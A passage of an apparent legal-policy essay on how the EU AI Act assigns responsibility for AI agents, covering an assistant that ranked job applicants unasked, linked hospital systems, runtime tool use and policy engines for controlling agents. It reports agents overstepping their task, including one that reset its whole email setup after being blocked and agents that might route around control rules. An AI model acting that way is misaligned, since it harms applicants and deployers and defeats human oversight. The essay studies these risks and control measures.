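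| The assistant ranks applicants while preparing a store | Nobody | Yes, judged by its effect | Unclear |

In the fourth case, unlike the third, no one decided to change the office assistant's purpose to selecting job applicants. The supplier did add the tools, the chain connected the mailbox, and the manager set a goal that couldn't be met without staff.

### The exemption for minor tasks, and Article 80

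A provider whose system does fall within Annex III can still avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3). It must show that the system is intended for at least one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
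- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers profiling, which data protection law defines as automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work.

The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, and Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be smaller than many providers expect. The draft guidelines exempt a system that writes job descriptions if a recruiter has already defined the required qualifications, but not if the system comes up with them itself. They also exempt a system that organises CVs in a searchable database.

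The draft also exempts a system that schedules interviews, on the grounds that this is purely logistical. But the recruitment agent in the first example emailed eight candidates and booked the first five to reply, so its scheduling decided who got an interview. The European Commission's approach to such cases is to assess a system's linked components together. A scheduling module loses the exemption if it belongs to a larger system whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person in a high-risk area.

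The draft applies this rule to agentic systems twice. One paragraph covers them if their linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The other denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. Read literally, the second paragraph would make an agent high-risk even if it only filed CVs in folders. The final version should keep the condition, because the risk to applicants comes from the combined effect of the agent's steps, not their number.

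A provider that uses the exemption assesses its own system. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must record the system's purpose, the Annex III use concerned, the condition it relies on and the reason the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in the EU database. If a market surveillance authority has reason to think that the system is high-risk, it evaluates the classification under Article 80. It can then order the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action, and can fine a provider that misclassified the system to get around the rules. Schnurr observes that much therefore depends on how well the provider documented its original assessment.

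Article 80 works reasonably well for a product like a CV organiser, because the provider has claimed an exemption and an authority can look up the claim. It fits the assistant in Ghent poorly. The assistant's supplier maintains that hiring was never an intended purpose, so it claimed no exemption, and an authority has no Article 6(3) self-assessment to re-examine and no database entry to find. The authority would first have to learn about the ranking, perhaps from a rejected applicant, who is unlikely to know that it happened, and then rely on its more general powers.

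### A purpose that nobody chose

Schnurr argues that Article 25(1)(c) fits poorly when a system's purpose arose from its own actions and nobody decided on it. The provision assumes that someone modifies the purpose, and it makes them the provider. If anything modified the purpose in Ghent, it was the assistant, and an AI system can't sign a declaration of conformity. Schnurr wants the Commission to explain how to allocate responsibility between the supplier of such a system and the organisation in which it acts.

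The argument is sound the first time this happens but weaker the second. Once the manager finds out how the interviews came about and gives the assistant the same goal for the next store, someone at the chain has chosen to let it select applicants. Even the first time, if the manager had seen the ranking and approved the invitations, that approval could count as the missing decision. The problem is hardest when the ranking stays hidden among dozens of intermediate steps, as it did here, because the chain can then repeat the practice for a year without anyone choosing it.

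The Commission's paragraphs on agents prevent a provider from splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking parts, but they still require an intended high-risk purpose. The draft bases that purpose on the provider's own description before the system goes on the market. That description doesn't change if a general assistant starts screening applicants eighteen months later, so the paragraphs don't solve this problem.

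The test for substantial modification compares a system with the version that its provider assessed. A general assistant has no initial conformity assessment to compare it with, so Schnurr concludes that the test doesn't carry over to it in the same way. Suppose the supplier adds planning and tool use to the assistant in an overnight update. A comparable update to the recruitment agent would probably require a new assessment. But no file sets out which behaviour the assistant's supplier had foreseen, so the update that made the Ghent ranking possible has no legal consequence under that test.

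The missing baseline is also a problem for a chain that accepts the role of provider, because the chain has no earlier tests to reuse and the supplier may update the product again next week. The chain could create its own baseline by recording the assistant's version, connected tools and permissions, and then testing that configuration on real hiring tasks. This works only if the supplier lets customers stay on one version or at least warns them before changing it.

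### Broad marketing and bare exclusions

Another part of the Commission's draft avoids the problem of emergent purposes by relying on the supplier's description of the assistant. If the supplier's materials present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The assistant would then be high-risk from the day it went on sale. Ranking applicants in Ghent would be one of the uses its supplier had offered, and the supplier would be the provider.

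An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. For example, a supplier can't rely on a clause that says "not for employment decisions" if its launch video shows a recruiter comparing candidates. The Commission wants limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that this may be hard to meet, since many suppliers of general-purpose AI explicitly advertise uses in HR and recruitment.

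Hogan Lovells, another law firm, calls the approach a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules that could reach both providers and deployers of chatbots and agentic systems. The concern is justified, because a supplier that fails to exclude high-risk uses might have to assess one assistant for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and asylum applications, even if most customers only want help with their email. The draft is also hard to reconcile with itself, since it states that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later uses foreseeability as a reason to bring a use within that purpose.

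Still, the Commission has a good argument about agents in particular. A supplier that advertises an assistant as able to "take any goal and get it done" is selling the ability to take steps the customer didn't ask for, and it should expect some of those steps to involve people.

The draft has an odd effect on Article 25, because the third route applies only to systems that are not yet high-risk. If vague marketing has already made the assistant high-risk, recruiters who use it to compare candidates don't turn the chain into a provider, and the chain has only a deployer's duties. If the supplier has coherently excluded hiring, the same recruiters may make the chain the provider, and the exclusion probably also releases the supplier from helping under Article 25(2). The chain has reason to read the supplier's website as carefully as its contract, because the website's wording may determine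 which company has to write the technical file.

This gives suppliers a strong incentive to exclude hiring throughout their materials while leaving the assistant just as capable of it. A better rule would be based on the assistant's behaviour as well as the supplier's wording. If a supplier excludes hiring but its assistant readily ranks 140 applicants without being asked, the exclusion doesn't accurately describe the product.

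### Who should answer for the ranking in Ghent

The company that trained the underlying model has the strongest causal link to the behaviour. The model's training largely explains why the assistant treats a vacancy as a problem to solve and a mailbox of applications as the way to solve it. A correction to the model would also reach every product built on it. But the model provider doesn't know which tools the assistant has, which mailbox the chain connected or what the job requires, and these determine whether anyone is harmed. The Act's conformity assessment applies to systems, and none of the three routes to provider status in Article 25(1) covers a company that only supplies the model. Making that company responsible for every use would turn nearly all capable models into high-risk products and erase the Act's distinction between risk levels.

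The supplier decided to let the assistant plan and act, and wrote the material that customers relied on. It can make the assistant stop when a task turns into an evaluation of applicants, and test whether this works. But it often can't see what happens inside a customer's systems, and Schnurr thinks it may be difficult or impossible for a supplier with a large customer base to monitor every downstream use. The supplier also didn't give the assistant access to job applications.

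The case for treating the chain as the provider is that it controls the data and the permissions, knows it is hiring, and gains from filling the posts. It is also the employer liable under discrimination law, whatever the AI Act provides. The objection is that the chain never chose to use AI for selection and may not know that it did. It would suddenly have duties it can't fulfil, since it can't explain how the supplier designed the assistant or what the model's training rewarded. This objection is strong for a family business with three shops, but weaker for a large chain that connected an autonomous assistant to its HR mailbox without asking what it might do there.

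The supplier should be responsible for rankings that its assistant makes unasked, because it is the only one of the three that can both anticipate them and prevent them in the product. The chain should become responsible once it learns of the practice and continues it. The Commission's draft partly supports this division, but only against suppliers whose exclusions are weak or inconsistent. If the exclusion is coherent and nobody at the chain chose the new purpose, there may be no provider of a high-risk system, and so nobody with a duty to assess it.

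A simple control would restore the missing decision by having the assistant stop before it evaluates applicants and tell the manager that the task now involves selecting people for jobs, which the supplier has excluded. If the chain has a separate, assessed hiring tool, the assistant could hand the applications over to it. If the manager can override the warning, an override would at least be a choice by the chain that an authority can find in a log. However, a manager in a hurry may click through without realising that this could make the chain a provider, so the chain should reserve the override for someone who understands that consequence.

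The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will explain in more detail when each of the three routes applies. For agents, the most useful addition would be a worked example like the one in Ghent that makes clear whether, when no human made the decision, the supplier remains responsible or there is no provider.

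## Linked hospital systems and tools supplied by other companies

The assistant in Ghent had a purpose that nobody had chosen or assessed. A different gap appears when every system has passed its own assessment and a customer connects them. Schnurr works through such a case in CERRE's paper on evolving systems. A large hospital has four high-risk AI systems from four vendors, linked through its clinical information system:

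- *System A* estimates before an operation how likely the patient is to die or suffer a major complication within 30 days.
- *System B* suggests during the operation how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- *System C* monitors vital signs on the ward and alerts staff when a patient gets worse. It alerts sooner for high-risk patients and later for low-risk ones, to spare nurses a flood of alarms.
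- *System D* helps allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimate of how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

A's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had described this update in advance in a change plan. But B and C now receive scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

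### A better score and a later alarm

Schnurr gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose A's score is the patient's risk in per cent, and B and C both treat a score of 10 or more as high-risk. C alerts the ward when its estimate of the chance of deterioration reaches 20% for high-risk patients, or 35% for everyone else. The old version of A overestimated the risk of patients over 75 by half, so a 78-year-old with a true risk of 8% scored 12. The new version correctly gives her a score of 8.

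On the second night after her operation, C's estimate for her reaches 20% at 1 a.m. and 35% at 5 a.m. C would have alerted a nurse at 1 a.m. before the update, but now does so at 5 a.m. B had also been less cautious with her anaesthetic.

A check for missing or impossible values wouldn't flag a score of 8, but for older patients that score no longer means the same thing. Under the old version, an older patient who scored below 10 had a true risk below about 6.7% (10 ÷ 1.5), and C's vendor had tested the 35% threshold only on older patients in that range. The threshold now also applies to older patients with a risk between 6.7% and 10%.

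The hospital may still be safer overall, since surgeons can plan better with accurate scores and nurses get fewer false alarms. Nobody knows whether it is, because nobody has tested the new A with the old B and C.

### Why none of the four needs a new assessment

| System | What the update does to it | Why it is not substantially modified |
|---|---|---|
| A | Its scores for older patients fall | The vendor planned and assessed the change in advance |
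| B | It treats fewer older patients with extra caution | Nobody changed B |
| C | It applies the 35% threshold to more older patients | Nobody changed C, and its vendor designed the threshold to follow A's score |
| D | Nothing directly, because C's estimates stay the same | Nobody changed D |

The hospital hasn't changed anything either. The four systems never had a conformity assessment as a group, so there is no baseline for judging whether the combination has been modified.

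If A's score counted as part of C because C can't set its threshold without it, the update would be a change to C that C's vendor hadn't foreseen. Under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the update would make A's vendor responsible for a competitor's ward monitor that it may never have seen, which the legislature can't have wanted.

Another option is to treat the four as one system, as the Commission's draft guidelines do with some linked systems. The hospital would be the obvious candidate for provider because it linked them. It is also the only party that can see all four systems, but few hospitals could write a technical file for them. The draft may not cover this case, however. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Nugteren reads it as covering configurations that jointly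 serve a single high-risk purpose, but the hospital's systems serve four. Schnurr leaves open where the modification occurs and how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital.

A's change plan is a better place to start. If the vendor knows that other systems set their thresholds by A's score, a plan that tests only A's own accuracy covers just part of what the update does. Annex IV requires the vendor to describe how A can interact with other AI systems, so the vendor can hardly claim not to know about such interactions. It can't test A with every product that a hospital might attach, but it can announce how far scores will shift for each age group and supply the old and new scores side by side for a month, so that the hospital can count how many patients change risk class.

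The Act does not clearly require anyone to make that comparison. Article 72(2) requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, but Nugteren points out that each provider sees only its own part. A's vendor sees accuracy improve, while C's vendor may eventually notice late alerts without knowing that A has changed. Schnurr finds that the Act largely does not address how companies in a value chain should tell each other about modifications.

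The hospital can fix some of this when it buys the systems. Nugteren proposes procurement templates in which deployers specify how systems must coordinate and what they must log. Such templates could also require notice before updates. C's vendor could also state in its instructions which version of A it used to validate C. Deployers have to follow the instructions, so someone at the hospital would have to decide whether to accept a new version of A.

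### Suppliers that nobody knew at the time of the assessment

The hospital knows its four vendors, but an agent can bring in a company that nobody at the provider or the deployer has heard of. Shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol let agents connect to tools and agents from other companies. Suppose the recruitment agent is also allowed to search an online registry of tools. An applicant submits a Georgian school certificate that none of the agent's twelve tools can assess. The agent finds another company's credential-checking agent in the registry, sends it the certificate, gets the answer "not equivalent" and proposes rejecting the applicant.

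Article 25(4), the Act's main rule on such suppliers, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party whose tools, services, components or processes are "used or integrated" in that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, also lists AI systems and AI models. Schnurr explains that the rule is meant to let providers that depend on other companies' inputs comply fully with the Act. For the recruitment agent's document reader, the agreement might cover error rates by document type, access for testing and notice of new versions.

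The duty in Article 25(4) also falls on suppliers. Unlike the duty in Article 25(2), it has no waiver for suppliers that have ruled out changing their systems into high-risk ones, so Schnurr considers it unclear whether they must still cooperate when someone builds such a system into a high-risk one. As adopted in 2024, Article 25(4) exempted free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so the duty did not cover much of what an agent might find in a registry.

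The credential checker raises a more basic difficulty, because a written agreement needs two parties that know of each other. Donnelly observes that no such relationship can exist when an agent picks its tools while it is running. The supplier often doesn't know that an agent has called its service, let alone that the call was part of a hiring decision.

Whether the duty applies depends on what "used" means. On a broad reading, the recruitment agent used the credential checker, so both companies were in breach as soon as the agent called it. On a narrow reading, Article 25(4) covers only parts that the provider itself builds in. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* page supports the narrow reading, because the recital refers to tools and services "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The broad reading puts a legal duty on a company that cannot know about it, but the narrow reading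 is worse because it lets a provider avoid the duty by leaving the choice of supplier to its agent.

### "Agentic Tool Sovereignty"

In *Agentic Tool Sovereignty*, a 2025 article on the European Law Blog, Jones argues that the Act's design is flawed. According to Donnelly, Jones calls the compliance framework "structurally inadequate" for agents that call third-party tools across jurisdictions on their own initiative. Jones describes a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is spread along the whole chain of companies and none of them ever has a complete picture of the agent's decisions, data flows and compliance. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* raises a related concern, that calling tools at runtime makes chains of actions harder to see and that dependence on foreign-controlled services weakens accountability. If the credential checker runs outside the EU, calling it sends the applicant's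 certificate out of the EU, and a market surveillance authority may never obtain the checker's test results.

Donnelly accepts much of this and adds a dilemma. If a call to a new third-party service counts as a substantial modification, every new tool requires a reassessment, which is absurd. If it doesn't, important changes in risk go unassessed. He expects that only new legislation can cover suppliers that don't know their tools are part of an agent.

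But the dilemma comes up only after an agent with access to an open registry has passed its first assessment, and it is hard to see how one could. No sample of test applications can show that an agent meets Articles 9 and 15 when it may add any tool on the internet, including ones that don't exist yet. Under the Act, high-risk agents of this kind therefore shouldn't be on the market. Calling the Act "structurally inadequate" thus seems too strong, although under internal control the provider itself has to conclude that its agent fails.

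### An agent limited to contracted tools

In reply to Jones, the provider can restrict the agent to tools from suppliers with which it has contracts. The agent then chooses among documented tools, which Nannini and colleagues treat as anticipated behaviour and not as a substantial modification, and Article 25(4) can apply to named parties. A list of contracted tools also limits what the agent can do, and under some proposals that limit is what gets assessed.

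The reply is good, but it has drawbacks. Suppose that 15 of the 300 weekly applications contain a document that no listed tool can handle. At ten minutes each, they take a recruiter two and a half hours a week. These applicants will mostly have foreign qualifications, and they now wait longer than everyone else, so the provider would have to check that its safeguard doesn't itself put them at a disadvantage.

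Contracts are also harder to get than the reply suggests. A small software company can't dictate terms to the firm that supplies its email or cloud service, and some suppliers will refuse to sign anything that mentions a high-risk system. The registry could help by admitting only suppliers that accept standard terms on information, testing and notice. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) similarly argues that platforms hosting many AI models, which the Act barely addresses, could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. Standard terms would supply the missing agreement, but they wouldn't provide evidence that the credential checker works well.

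The list also does little about a supplier that changes a listed tool without notice. Suppose the travel-time calculator returns driving times until its supplier switches the default to public transport. The travel time for an applicant from a village outside town rises from 20 minutes to 70, and the agent stops inviting people like her. The tool has the same name and still returns a valid number of minutes, but the meaning of that number has changed, as it did with the hospital's risk score.

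A contract clause requiring notice of changes helps if the supplier realises that the change matters to a hiring agent, but a mapping company might well not realise this. If the supplier offers it, a clause that lets the provider stay on one version is stronger. The provider can also test the tool, for example by sending the calculator the same fifty journeys every night and comparing the answers. This costs almost nothing and would have revealed the switch by the next morning. Such a test works badly for web search, because search results are supposed to change.

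A listed tool may also have its own suppliers. The contracted translation service might start sending text in rare languages to another company's agent, and the recruitment agent would still receive the same kind of text as before. The provider can require its suppliers to disclose such arrangements, but it has no contract with the companies those suppliers use.

### The Mila proposals

Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, focuses on systems that interact across company boundaries and makes nine recommendations. The brief's most striking evidence is an experiment in which two language models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to interaction. But the title of the paper reporting the experiment, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, suggests something narrower,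 that a person who wants insecure code can get it by combining two models. The models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, are also long out of date. The hospital example, though hypothetical, better illustrates accidental failure.

Nugteren sensibly recommends that providers test types of interaction, such as conflicting instructions or a partner with different goals, because they can't test against every possible partner. The software company could build a few fake credential checkers, including one that is often wrong, one that contradicts itself and one that requests far more personal data than it needs, and see how the recruitment agent responds to each. Providers would also have to document how their systems behave in interactions and state where they haven't tested this. A note that C has been tested only with the old version of A would take a minute to write and might have prevented the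 late alarm.

The brief also recommends that the Commission consider classifying agents above certain thresholds of autonomy or capability as high-risk, whatever their use. The risk is real, because a credential checker sold as a general document service may have no high-risk duties even when its answers determine who gets an interview. But the change would also cover many agents that play no part in such decisions, and it would not help the hospital, where all four systems are already high-risk.

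For incidents, Nugteren recommends verifiable identifiers for agents, logs that let investigators reconstruct an interaction, and joint investigations by the companies involved. The brief cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30% of them. Today's models would probably do better, but the study gave its investigators the complete logs. If the applicant with the Georgian certificate complained, the software company could show only that its agent had asked a question and received an answer. The reasons for the answer, "not equivalent", would be in the credential company's records, which it may have had no duty to keep.

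## Proposals to assess a bounded operating envelope

A list of contracted tools limits what an agent can do, without anyone having to predict what it will do. Several proposals would focus the assessment mainly on such limits. An agent's *operating envelope* is the set of stated limits on tools, data, actions and conditions within which the provider has assessed it. The provider shows that the agent works acceptably inside these limits and that software outside the language model keeps it there. This replaces listing the agent's action sequences.

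Assessing a bounded envelope is appealing largely because it leaves far fewer cases to check. With twelve tools, the recruitment agent has about 62 billion possible sequences of ten tool calls. If a control program allowed or blocked each call based on four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has read health data and whether a recruiter has approved the message, there would be only 192 cases, 16 combinations of facts for each tool. An assessor could check them all in an afternoon, and the results would hold for every sequence, including ones nobody had imagined. But they would cover only the program's decisions, not whether the agent chooses good candidates.

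### The precedent in automated driving

EU law already allows driverless vehicles to be approved for use within stated limits. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", such as certain areas, times of day or types of road. A manufacturer declares this domain when it applies for approval, and must show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" within it, meaning no higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

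*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicle approval as a check of whether the manufacturer's evidence is correct and complete. Manufacturers don't have to list every traffic situation, but the authority judges whether their tests cover enough scenarios. The authority also spot-checks the safety argument and performs or orders some tests of its own. It must also check critical scenarios, such as what the vehicle does when it reaches the edge of its domain.

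Manufacturers can benefit from a narrow operating domain, as automated parking shows. EU rules had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* made unlimited registrations possible for vehicles that park themselves. In return, these vehicles may not exceed 30 km/h while parking and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. Testers place the smallest road user the system can detect, or a substitute object, behind curves and at both ends of ramps. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the domain.

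The comparison with agents fails in several respects. A vehicle can measure much of its domain with sensors, but many of the recruitment agent's limits depend on the meaning of what it reads. Software can easily misjudge whether an email reveals an illness, or whether a web page is about the applicant or a namesake. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* also gives car makers a shared taxonomy of operating conditions. The public parts of the AI Act's draft standards contain nothing similar for an agent's tools, data and permissions.

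Stopping is also less safe for an agent than for a vehicle, which can usually pull over when it leaves its domain. If the recruitment agent stops after inviting an applicant but before entering the interview in the calendar, the applicant will turn up at a store where nobody expects her.

Vehicles and agents differ most in where the danger comes from. A vehicle can only steer, brake, accelerate and signal. Whether these actions are dangerous depends mostly on its surroundings, so a list of conditions describes its limits fairly well. An agent can do harm in ordinary conditions by combining actions that are harmless on their own, so its envelope has to restrict combinations of actions as well as conditions.

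### Inventories, snapshots and drift thresholds

Nannini and colleagues give providers advice that amounts to a practical version of envelope approval, though they don't propose a formal scheme. The provider first lists everything the agent can do to the outside world, then checks whether each tool processes personal data, interfaces with a connected product, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector. Nearly all of the recruitment agent's tools process personal data.

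The inventory then becomes a fixed catalogue, and the agent can call only the tools in it. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving the agent credentials only for the action it is about to perform, so that it can't access the personnel database while it books interviews. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives similar advice in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It suggests that the catalogue also record each service's version and its reliability in different contexts. It also proposes hard limits on the number of steps, and "circuit breakers" that stop the agent automatically if it gets stuck in a loop or starts reading data in bulk.

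The provider saves a versioned snapshot of the agent's tools, memory and policy settings at set intervals. Nannini and colleagues argue that without these snapshots, a provider can't distinguish a lasting shift from ordinary variation between runs. Because the recruitment agent keeps no memory, its snapshot would contain only the model version, the instructions, the tools and their permissions. If the agent started inviting fewer people in March, the company could compare the February and March snapshots to see what had changed. A supplier's unannounced change to its own service wouldn't appear in the snapshots, so the company would still need to test the tools.

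The last element is a set of thresholds. The provider compares the agent's behaviour with the results of the conformity assessment, and a deviation beyond a threshold triggers a review. A written procedure then determines whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

Nannini and colleagues suggest no figures, but a threshold might work as follows. Suppose the recruitment agent consulted the personnel database for 3% of applicants in its tests, or about nine in a normal week of 300, and the company orders a review whenever the weekly count reaches 18. Chance alone would trigger a review about once every four years. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the count would reach 18 in roughly half of all weeks, so a review would probably begin within two weeks. By comparison, the company would need 14 weeks to detect a fall in the invitation rate from 30% to 28%. With a comparable threshold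 for each of the twelve tools, the company would have to investigate about three false alarms a year.

This is a sensible early warning that takes little effort. But it only counts how often the agent uses a tool, and the agent could start using the personnel database for a worse purpose without using it more often.

### Policies on paths

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) express limits on combinations of actions mathematically. They start from the premise that the violations organisations worry about often arise from a sequence of actions. For example, an agent that reads a database and then sends an email may leak data, even though each action is harmless on its own. They propose a *policy engine*, a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out, taking into account everything the agent has already done in that task.

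Their *path* is a detailed record of a sequence of actions. Each step has a type, an input and an output, and calls a language model, calls a tool or delegates to another agent. The notation below is slightly simplified.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent, with registered details such as its purpose, owner and tools | The recruitment agent |
| sᵢ | Step number i: its type, input and output | A web search, the query and the results |
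| Pᵢ | The path so far, from s₁ to sᵢ | Everything the agent has done for this applicant |
| s′ | The proposed next step: its type and input, but no output yet | An email that the agent wants to send |
| Σ | Facts that the engine records about all the organisation's agents | Which agents have read personnel files |
| πⱼ | Policy number j | "Don't send health data to outsiders" |
| m | The number of policies | 20 |
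| vᵢ | The combined violation score for the step proposed after step i | 0.9 |
| δ | The rule that turns a score into a decision | "Block anything above 0.8" |
| v_T | The violation score at the last step of the task | 0.01 |
| u | The value of the completed task | 1 if the agent finishes, 0 if it doesn't |
| B | The risk budget | 0.1 |

Each policy is a function πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s′, Σ) that returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the proposed step would violate that policy. The function must be deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same number for the same inputs. An auditor can then reproduce any decision from the log, even though the agent itself is unpredictable. The engine combines the policies into one score:

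vᵢ = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₘ)

The score is meant to be the probability that the step violates at least one policy. The decision rule δ then lets the step pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, for example by asking a person for approval. An approval becomes part of the path, so it can lower later scores.

Across all its agents, the organisation tries to maximise the expected total of u while keeping the expected total of v_T at or below B. A budget of 0.1 means that, at any given moment, it tolerates an expected 0.1 tasks that end in a violation. The formula has to include u because, without it, an engine that blocked everything would be perfect.

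Ordinary access control is a special case in which the policy depends only on the agent and the type of step, and returns either 0 or 1. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes some paths less likely but doesn't prevent the agent from taking them.

The framework is clear and useful, but multiplying the terms gives the right probability only if violations of different policies are independent. If two policies each return 0.3 because of the same fact, the combined score is 0.51, although the real probability may still be 0.3. The paper also states that the score doesn't "grow artificially" with the number of policies, but later warns that many low scores could together block an action that no single policy would block.

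The budget is also based on the wrong step. Suppose the agent leaks data in an email at step six, then marks the application as processed at step seven. Under the paper's rule against leaks, a step that sends nothing outside scores 0, so v_T is 0 and the leak never counts towards the budget. The highest score among the steps the agent carried out would be a better measure.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows the probabilities. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of steps with that score are violations, and checking this requires many runs labelled by people. Kaptein and colleagues call this calibration the central open problem. Even the policy engine being developed by Kyvvu, the Dutch company where Kaptein and Khan work, currently uses its scores only to indicate severity. The paper reports no experiments. For now, B is therefore not a measured risk, and simple rules that block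 or allow an action are more useful to an assessor than the budget.

### Three permitted steps that reveal an illness

The recruitment agent offers a good test of such rules. An applicant for a checkout job mentions in her cover letter that she left a bakery two years ago for treatment of multiple sclerosis. To confirm the dates, the agent finds the bakery's email address online and writes to ask whether she worked there until her treatment for multiple sclerosis began, which may reveal her illness to an owner who never knew why she left.

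The agent needs permission for all three actions. It can't screen applicants without reading their letters, and web search is one of its twelve tools. The company can't ban emails to outsiders, because every applicant is an outsider. A filter that examines only the text of an email might detect a mention of the illness, but the same words could be proper in a reply to the applicant herself.

Kaptein and colleagues' rule against leaks takes the agent's earlier steps into account. The company gives each kind of data a sensitivity level, and the engine records the highest level the agent has accessed during the task. If the agent tries to send something outside, the score is that level divided by the maximum possible level. Suppose the maximum is 10, a work history counts as 4 and health data as 9, and the company blocks scores above 0.8. The rule would then block an agent that had accessed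 the health data (0.9) from sending anything outside, but not one that had accessed only the work history (0.4).

| Proposed step | Check of permitted tools | Highest sensitivity so far | Score under the path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Search the web for the bakery | Allowed | 9 | 0 |
| Email the bakery | Allowed | 9 | 0.9, so the engine blocks it |

The rule catches the disclosure, but an email inviting the applicant to an interview would also score 0.9, because it too leaves the company. The agent could no longer invite anyone who had mentioned an illness, so the privacy safeguard would cause disability discrimination. A better rule would record whose file the agent has read, allow messages to that person, and require a recruiter's approval for messages to anyone else.

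The company could prevent this particular leak more simply with an email tool that can write only to the current applicant than with a policy engine. But the agent could also reveal the illness in a search query, a text message or a passage sent for translation. In the table, the web search scores 0 only because the company didn't classify a search as sending data outside. A rule that covers every tool that can send data outside is more reliable than a separate fix for each one, provided that the company has identified them all.

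The rule also depends on the sensitivity labels, so the score can be wrong even though the calculation is deterministic. If the program that labels the letters misses a remark about "my treatment", the engine treats the letter as an ordinary work history and gives the email to the bakery a score of only 0.4. An assessor should therefore test the labelling separately, with letters that mention illness indirectly.

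The AEPD recommends a much simpler check, the "rule of 2", which comes from browser security and was later adapted for AI agents by Meta and others. Without human supervision, an agent should do at most two of three things: process input that nobody has checked, access sensitive information and take actions automatically. The recruitment agent does all three, since strangers write the applications, the applications contain personal data and the agent sends emails. The company needs both the applications and the data, so a person would have to approve the agent's actions.

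That might be less of a burden than it sounds. If the agent sends one message per applicant, a recruiter would have 300 messages to approve each week, which would take five hours at a minute each. Another advantage is that an assessor can apply the rule before the sale by looking at the tools and permissions. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum focused on cybersecurity, and it doesn't address whether the agent's information is accurate or its choices are fair.

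### How wide to draw the limits

A narrow envelope is easy to defend but may leave the agent with little to offer customers. If the recruitment agent could only read tidy applications, score them and pass everything else to a recruiter, it would be hard to distinguish from conventional ranking software. Widening the envelope makes the agent more useful but gives an assessor less information about what it will do. For example, "the agent may use its twelve tools in any order to screen applicants" excludes almost nothing. Similarly, in the driving standard, a "level 5" vehicle can drive anywhere, so its domain is unlimited. A general office assistant has a similarly broad envelope.

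Nannini and colleagues call defining and monitoring the envelope "an unsolved engineering problem" for agents with broad access to tools. Bristows points out that an agent's envelope continues to take shape after deployment as the agent acquires tools, memory and permissions. If a provider lets customers add tools freely, the envelope it assessed may therefore no longer apply by the time the agent starts work.

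Supporters reasonably propose to address the problem of width by adjusting the limits through experiment. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The software company could do this with its 5,000 test applications. If the rule on health data would have stopped 400 emails and 390 of them were ordinary invitations, the company would know that the rule was too strict before it harmed any applicant. The AEPD adds that autonomy can vary with the risk. For example, the agent could look up travel times freely but need approval for anything irreversible.

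Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a restriction may also push an agent onto a path that nobody anticipated. This is roughly what happened in *Agents of Chaos*, when an agent that couldn't delete an email reset its entire email setup. If the engine blocks only emails to the bakery, the recruitment agent might send a text message instead. An agent that can write and run code may get around the engine altogether, so Kaptein and colleagues consider it necessary to restrict or isolate code execution in high-risk uses. They also assume that agents don't deliberately plan around the rules, which they think is reasonable for current agents but call a "fragile assumption". An assessor would want some evidence for it.

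A more serious objection is that an agent can cause harm while staying inside the envelope. When the agent ranked eleven former employees on their old appraisals, it used permitted tools, sent no data to outsiders and stayed within its limit of ten calls. No limit on its reach would have stopped it. The path for each of the eleven might look unobjectionable on its own, because the unfairness lies in how they were treated compared with the other 201 applicants.

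A policy engine can deal with this case. Its shared record Σ could show which applicants the agent had judged on appraisals, and a policy could forbid using appraisals unless they were available for every applicant. But somebody has to think of that policy first. Other policies will be hard to write at all, because "don't underrate people with unusual careers" doesn't translate into a condition on tool calls.

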